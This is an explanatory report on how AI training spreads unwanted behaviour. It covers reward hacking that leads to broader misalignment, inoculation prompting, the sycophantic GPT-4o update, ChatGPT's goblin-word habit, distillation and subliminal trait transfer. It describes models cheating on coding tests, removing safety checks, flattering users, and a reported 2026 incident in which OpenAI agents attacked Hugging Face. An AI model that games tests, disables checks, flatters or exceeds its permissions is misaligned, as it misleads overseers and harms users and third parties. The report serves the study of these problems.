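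The effect varies between models. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained three newer models on the same kind of data and asked them unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers rose from 12.0% to 30.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, but only from 11.8% to 12.7% for Google's Gemma-4-31B, and it stayed at zero for OLMo-3.1-32B. The prompts in this test asked for the unwanted behaviour, so the figures do not measure how often ordinary users would encounter it.

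These studies used supervised fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The grader did not detect tampering with the tests, and by the end of training the model cheated about 80% of the time. A copy trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

Both copies scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the copy rewarded for cheating was more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it did not have. It was also more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective. Both tendencies grew during training. Since the copies differed only in their graders, this is good evidence that rewarding the cheating caused the change. The pattern fits a wider habit of deception better than a general turn towards malice.

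In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a broader effect, emergent misalignment, in a model that had learned to cheat in the company's production training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further training with human feedback left this model misaligned in some contexts. A result from production training is more relevant to released models than one from a dataset of deliberate errors. But outsiders cannot easily examine a company's environments and models, and the OpenAI result shows that learned cheating does not always lead to open malice.

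### Characters inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for changes inside GPT-4o that might explain emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Theirs had 2.1 million features. The search had three steps:

1. They measured how active each feature was on the test questions before and after training on wrong answers, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
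2. They artificially raised each of these features in the original GPT-4o and lowered it in the misaligned models. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, and limited each change so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.
3. They read the texts that activated these ten features most strongly.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising it made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain. Lowering it reduced misalignment in the models trained on bad code or advice. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

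The team's explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model reads text by and about many kinds of people and may learn to imitate them. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write bad code. Training on bad code therefore strengthens the malicious character, and this character also affects the model's answers on other subjects. In terms of the linear compliment policy, the character is a feature that almost all conversations share.

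A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model's answers come from a helpful character with a weight of 99.9% and a malicious one with 0.1%. The helpful character writes insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50%. By Bayes' rule, each insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. Its weight rises to 4.8% after one example and 71% after two, which changes the model's answers on every subject. Real training adjusts a network gradually and does not follow Bayes' rule, but it can favour a general explanation of the examples in a similar way.

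The experiments support this account but also complicate it. The ten features were selected because they controlled misalignment, so their effect on it is not surprising. Their effect across models trained on different subjects is more informative. In the main comparison, the toxic persona feature also rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. However, raising that feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while raising a satire feature did increase factual errors. No trained model's misbehaviour exactly matched the pattern produced by a single feature. The results therefore fit a mixture of characters or habits better than a single malicious character.

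The toxic persona feature may also be an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples and found misaligned answers when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the data was bad. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests, even though that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

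### How few examples reverse the change

A small amount of further training can reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. That makes 140 examples, though the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

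A model may pass standard alignment tests and still misbehave in contexts that resemble its bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models then appeared aligned on standard questions. But even after 10,000 conversations, they gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

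Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. When the questions came with the request for a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was 22.3% even when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and never to one bored on a road trip.

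The models learned from the good examples to behave well in similar contexts, but this did not fully carry over to contexts like those of the bad examples. The rapid recovery that Wang and colleagues observed may therefore be better evidence of how the models answer ordinary questions than of how they answer requests that resemble the original insecure code.

### Rewarding good conduct

OpenAI's researchers have also tested whether good conduct spreads. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations in which a model could show traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, on subjects including health, education, science, law and engineering. Many of the conversations put the model under pressure or gave it a reason to behave badly. The team mixed a small share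 of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning data and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and the same amount of reinforcement learning compute.

The model trained on these traits did better than the other model on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and other conduct. Both models received the same amount of reinforcement learning, so extra training alone cannot explain the difference. The team also did not prepare the model with artificial documents designed to bring out the desired behaviour.

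Two further experiments tested transfer between subjects. When all the trait conversations were about health, the model still improved on tests of reward hacking, deception and general misalignment. When the team left health and science out of the conversations, the model still improved on health tests scored with criteria written by doctors.

These results mirror emergent misalignment, but they do not show that the model acquired a better general character. The transfer could come from several useful habits. For example, a health conversation can reward a model for admitting uncertainty, which directly helps in a test of honesty about something else. The count of 44 does not measure the size of the improvements, and the evaluations are not 44 separate confirmations because several measured related conduct. OpenAI created the training data, trained the models and ran the tests, some of which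 are internal, so independent researchers still need to repeat the work.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the improvement. Prompts telling the models to play harmful characters affected the trained model less than the comparison model, while prompts for more helpful health answers improved both about equally. In a separate test, the team fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice. The one trained on beneficial traits kept its good conduct outside medicine far better. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so, as the team acknowledges, ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

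### Telling the model that the act is allowed

Developers cannot always find every flaw in a reward or remove every bad example. Inoculation prompting leaves them in place but changes the instructions during training. If a coding model is likely to learn to cheat on tests, developers use the training prompt to instruct it to write code that passes only those tests. They remove this instruction before releasing the model.

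The two characters in the earlier calculation show why this might help. When the prompt asks for insecure code, the helpful character may write it as often as the malicious one. An insecure example is then no longer evidence for either character, and the malicious character's weight stays at 0.1%. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

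In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always spoke Spanish, the trained model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They then added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the one on reward hacking. This greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

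A prompt that names the narrow behaviour can also reduce the narrow behaviour itself. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen-2-7B on programming answers that all cheated on a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, probably because it learned how to write and format code from the examples without learning to cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid a certain programming language, worked much less well.

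If the explanation is right, prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly should also protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the strength of this effect and the protection in four cases. But their prompts also worked on Qwen-2-7B, even though none of them made it cheat before training, so this can't be the whole explanation. Wording also mattered in ways that are hard to predict. An instruction to "behave as if" a user's answer was correct reduced sycophancy much more than one to "respond as if" it was.

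The two characters also show why a weak prompt may fail over time. If the prompt leads the helpful character to write insecure code only half as often as the malicious one, each example doubles the malicious character's odds, and ten examples raise its weight to about 51%. In preliminary experiments on cheating and on toxic replies, Wichers and colleagues found that the prompt's protection could weaken with longer training. They suspect a different cause, that training gradually changes how the model interprets the instruction.

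Both of these papers used SFT. The main evidence from reinforcement learning is the production experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in that experiment. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also mention a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

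In reinforcement learning, unlike in SFT, a prompt that permits cheating makes cheating more common in the attempts the policy is trained on, so reward reinforces it more often. One remedy, called recontextualisation, is to generate the attempts with a prompt that discourages cheating and then train on them as if the prompt had allowed it.

### When the suppressed behaviour returns

Inoculation can tie the unwanted behaviour to a type of prompt instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues tested models inoculated against three kinds of bad training data. The models behaved well on ordinary questions, but the misalignment returned when they were given the inoculation prompt, harmless prompts of a similar form, or even prompts with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had already found that the instruction "You write secure code" could trigger misalignment in a model inoculated against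 insecure code.

Training on the model's own answers reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. That makes the result relevant to reinforcement learning, although Dubiński and colleagues used SFT on those answers, without a reward. They still consider inoculation potentially useful because it often reduces misbehaviour even when a prompt contains a trigger.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that most strongly bring the behaviour back produce internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's. This agrees with the theory that behaviour carries over between contexts that a network treats as similar. Replacing the English instruction with a made-up word does not necessarily stop the behaviour from returning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), prompts that replaced the word with ordinary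 synonyms often still triggered misalignment, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

A few clean examples can sharpen the boundary. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied training data in which a wanted trait, such as historical background, usually appeared with an unwanted one, such as dangerous advice about extreme sports. Only 5% of the examples were free of the unwanted trait. The team repeated these until they made up a quarter of the training, and paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

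In all six experiments, the unwanted trait appeared under unrelated prompts less often than it did with ordinary inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts helped less, so the variety of prompts contributed to the improvement. Labelling bad examples as clean made the unwanted trait much more common elsewhere, but the opposite mistake did little harm.

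Prompts also fail when the model cannot or will not follow them. Riché and colleagues found that inoculation prompts did not prevent a model from learning hate speech it had refused to write, or a cipher it could not yet use. Their alternative is an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted behaviour. The developer attaches it during training, keeps it fixed, and removes it afterwards. It worked in both cases and created fewer unexpected triggers, but its basic form also suppressed more of the wanted behaviour. Across all nine experiments, the results were too uncertain to show how much better it was than the alternatives.

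Africa and Holmes instead trained the meaning of a new token and used that token as the whole inoculation prompt. They removed the token before release, so users could not type it. The table shows their results with the *School of Reward Hacks* data. "Clean examples" is the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues. The first three columns of results show, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the model gamed the measure of success when the prompt did not ask for this. The last two show the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the prompt did ask for the unwanted behaviour.

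| Model | Gaming, no inoculation | Gaming, clean examples | Gaming, new token | Misaligned, clean examples | Misaligned, new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 14.7% | 1.6% |
| Gemma | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| OLMo | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Both methods greatly reduced gaming in Qwen and Gemma, and the new token also made broad misalignment harder to trigger. In OLMo, however, the English prompt created a trigger for misalignment that ordinary training had not. None of OLMo's answers in this test were misaligned without inoculation, but 4.0% were after inoculation with clean examples.

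The new token hides the behaviour without deleting it. In a separate test with advice about extreme sports, an automated search using the model's weights found prompts that brought back part of the behaviour in Gemma and OLMo, but not in Qwen. The method also failed against sycophancy and harassment. When prompted to treat a user's wrong answer as correct, Qwen agreed 61.5% of the time after training with the new token, compared with 50.3% after inoculation with clean examples.

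## Records from deployed systems that serve many users

Experiments with simulated users show what a policy can learn from a given reward. The number of people who encounter the learned behaviour depends on what developers do with the policy. A released chatbot answers millions of people, and some of its answers become training data for other models.

### How a habit multiplies

Most users of a chatbot get their answers from copies of the same network. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If each received one answer a week, a habit found in one answer in 10,000 would appear 50,000 times a week. The copies can share a habit without communicating because they all use the same weights. A habit can also spread from one prompt to others that share features with it.

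A model's answers can become training data for its successor. *DeepSeek-R1* describes doing this deliberately through rejection sampling, in which an intermediate model writes many solutions and the developers use the good ones for supervised fine-tuning. It also reports that some web pages in the pretraining data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's base model may have accidentally learned from those models indirectly.

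Distillation transfers a learned behaviour to a different network, possibly one that another company runs. If the original developer later corrects the behaviour in the original network, the distilled network will still have it.

An agent can also reuse a written procedure, such as a developer's instruction or a "skill" file with directions for a task. The habit is then stored in the text rather than in the model's weights. A developer can read and edit the text, but a mistake in it affects every session that loads it. The hints that models wrote for themselves in the button game were a small example of such a procedure.

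### Creature words in ChatGPT

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for one optional personality.

OpenAI first noticed its models' growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the chatbot was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked the team investigating the complaints to count the mentions. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, but GPT-5.4 used the words even more.

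The company then found that the words were most common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which adds a system prompt with instructions to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned the word about 78 times as often as other responses. But a third of mentions came from users who had not chosen Nerdy.

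To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without them.

This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not immediately explain mentions without it. OpenAI tracked the words during training, both with and without the prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For instance, if the rate with the prompt had gone from 1% to 5%, a rate of 0.01% without it would have gone to about 0.05%. Equal proportional growth leaves the ratio between the two groups unchanged, so the habit could spread everywhere and still be concentrated among Nerdy users.

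Training new models on earlier models' answers could make the habit grow further. Reward makes creature words more common in rollouts, developers put some of those rollouts into the SFT data, and the next model learns to use the words. Suppose 1% of answers mention a creature, and developers are 1.5 times as likely to keep those answers as others. If each new model reproduces the share in its training data, the rate passes 2% after two rounds and reaches about 7% after five. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal habits, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

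OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training examples that contained them. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 in Codex a written instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request. The instruction applies to every session that loads it but doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblin references back.

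### How well the creature-word evidence shows cause

The evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words is fairly good, because the audit compared answers to the same problems. If the words had made no difference, the reward should have favoured them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not say how many datasets it examined. The reported 76.2% would fit 16 of 21 datasets, in which case chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 1% of the time. OpenAI also picked out this reward because it stood out among several, which makes a coincidence somewhat more likely. The company does not report how much the words raised the score.

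The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training to other prompts is weaker. Creature mentions rose together in both conditions, but something else in the same training run could have caused both increases, such as another reward for lively writing or creature words already in the SFT data. OpenAI does not report a direct test, which would train two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare them under ordinary prompts.

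The fall in mentions after March does not settle the matter either. If Nerdy users had switched to other personalities and seen goblins at the usual rate for those, total mentions would have dropped by about two-thirds without any change to the model. The fall therefore shows the effect of the prompt rather than of the earlier training. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence that the habit had become independent of the prompt, because none of its users could select Nerdy, but it does not show whether the habit came from the reward, the SFT data or both.

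Transfer followed by reuse of the model's answers remains the most plausible explanation. It accounts for the concentration among Nerdy users, the parallel rise elsewhere and the persistence in GPT-5.5. Separate experiments have shown that reward and fine-tuning can change behaviour outside the training context.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

A year earlier, a change in rewards had affected ChatGPT's default behaviour for everyone. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

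The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

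Adding a reward based on user ratings can make training favour flattery over honesty if the ratings carry enough weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

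OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares groups of users who receive different versions, the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they could miss sycophancy in much the same way as the new reward. A model that had learned to earn users' approval would be expected to do well on them.

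Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The full withdrawal took about 24 hours.

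Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an optional early trial, and announce small updates more clearly. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose from several default personalities. The Nerdy reward that later spread creature words came from training for a similar personality feature.

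There is strong evidence that the update caused the flattery, because the behaviour appeared with the new version and OpenAI removed it by restoring the old one. The evidence about which part of the update was responsible is much weaker, because OpenAI changed several things at once and does not report testing the update with each change removed in turn. It calls its explanation an early assessment. Experiments by Williams and colleagues make the role of user ratings more credible, since their chatbot also learned to please the simulated users who rated it. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it does not say whether GPT-4o flattered some groups of users more than others.

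### Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models

DeepSeek-AI deliberately copied R1's reasoning into other models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it collected about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 of other tasks, including writing and role-playing. It used these examples as part of R1's own training, then to fine-tune Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models did no reinforcement learning of their own.

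DeepSeek-AI also applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a model with 32 billion parameters. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), its distilled models did better than the smaller models it tried to train this way. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the distilled versions with 32 and 70 billion parameters also beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini on mathematics and programming tasks.

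When a small model seldom solves hard problems, reinforcement learning has few successes to reinforce, whereas training on R1's solutions gives the model successful examples from the start. Yue and colleagues similarly found that imitating a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve. A longer or better-designed run of DeepSeek-AI's direct training might have narrowed the difference. Still, the comparison shows that a developer can discover a strategy once, in a very large model, and then reproduce it in many others with little compute.

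DeepSeek-AI released the distilled models publicly, so it cannot correct every copy. Fine-tuning a student model on R1's complete answers can also teach it R1's style and mistakes along with the intended reasoning skill.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can even acquire a trait that its training examples never mention. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

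1. The teacher receives an instruction to love cats, for example, and then continues lists of numbers.
2. A filter removes every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. A student learns to reproduce the remaining answers without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favourite animal?"

The student model often names the teacher model's favourite. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B. They also found it when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers.

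Their theory depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. A linear model illustrates the idea. Let training change the teacher's weights by Δ, so that its output on a list of numbers with features x differs from the student's by x·Δ. One step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

η(x·Δ)x

where η is the step size, with constant factors included. The product of this change with Δ is η(x·Δ)², which is never negative. Whatever the numbers are, imitating them cannot move the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change.

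Suppose the teacher's training raised one weight by 0.5, and that weight affects both number lists and answers about animals. If number lists depend equally on a second weight, one training step with η = 0.1 raises both of the student's weights by 0.05. This moves the student's answer about animals a tenth of the way towards the teacher's, though the student was trained only on number lists. If the two models had started with different weights, training would also correct for that difference, which could move the answer away from the teacher's. In deep networks, the same weight may also have unrelated functions in two models.

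Later work shows that a shared starting model is not necessary, although Cloud and colleagues' experiments suggested that it might be. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested variants of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Each student learned from a teacher that favoured a particular animal, and the team compared each student with controls that had learned from ordinary numbers. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to choose the animal, and the median rise in probability among those students.

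| What the teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect was statistically detectable in every row, and also between models of different sizes and designs. But it was much weaker between different models, and the strongest examples in Pythia often required long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

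Some of the signal is in the numbers themselves. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher chose each number first. These lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so the form of the signal seems to vary between models.

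A shared starting model mattered less in on-policy distillation, where a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is less surprising than transfer through numbers, because the teacher's predictions for each next word include probabilities for animal names even when the student's text contains none. A developer who filtered only the text would therefore miss this route. When the team excluded 43 animal names from the training signal in one version of the test, the effect fell sharply.

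In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns a similar shift by imitating the teacher's numbers. Removing this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. They think transfer between models is weak because different models represent the same concept in different directions.

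### How durable hidden traits are

Subliminal learning can depend heavily on the prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the student model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the system prompt was empty during testing, the rate was 12.9%. With a system prompt naming ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9%, but it again fell to about 13% when the system prompt was empty during testing.

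The effect also varied with the settings of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of weights added to the network. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the network's weights instead. But Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the weights in Pythia, so LoRA is not always necessary. The two experiments used different models and training settings, which may explain the disagreement.

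Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait could survive repeated copying. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to prefer owls, had it write number lists, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. That copy then wrote the lists for the next, and they repeated this for ten generations. Averaged over three such chains, the share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% in the first teacher to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. After the first drop, each generation mentioned owls about 90% as often as the one before, on average. The original model mentioned no owls in 300 answers.

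When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction associated with the trait. Adding a tenth-generation model's average shift to the original model made the original model mention owls even without the system prompt, so the trait had not vanished.

These chains are not a typical sample, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting teachers for how many of their answers passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher mostly answered in words, so few examples passed the filter and the trait disappeared. Each generation also started from the same base model and trained only on its predecessor's numbers, whereas commercial models change more between versions and learn from many sources.

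Creature words appear openly in the examples, so they are easier to find. Filtering them out removes the most direct way for a successor to learn them. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a related preference could sometimes remain in the filtered data, but OpenAI's account gives no evidence that this happened with goblins.

### What company accounts can and cannot show

Companies can use deployment records to measure a model's habits that are too rare to appear reliably in a laboratory test. If a word appears in one answer in 10,000, a test with 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of including it. A week of ChatGPT's traffic contains enough examples to compare personalities and model versions. The requests also come from real people, unlike those from the simulated users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

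Neither of OpenAI's accounts provides a control group that isolates the suspected cause. OpenAI measured the rise in "goblin" after GPT-5.1 by comparing two periods, and users may have asked about different things in each. Its A/B tests of the GPT-4o update did have a control group, but OpenAI had not designed them to detect sycophancy and gives no figures from them. Its explanations therefore rely on internal comparisons that outsiders cannot repeat.

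The company also decides what to publish and when. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o update as "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller one that followed. The fuller account still omits how often the model flattered people. The creature-word account gives percentages and relative increases, but not the share of answers that contained the word "goblin". Both cases became public after people noticed something odd, so they cannot show how many other habits went unnoticed.

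Similar behaviour in many copies may also have more than one cause. In July 2026, more than 700 instances of OpenAI's agents took part in an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. The agents also exchanged messages, so their shared weights are not the only possible explanation. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July.
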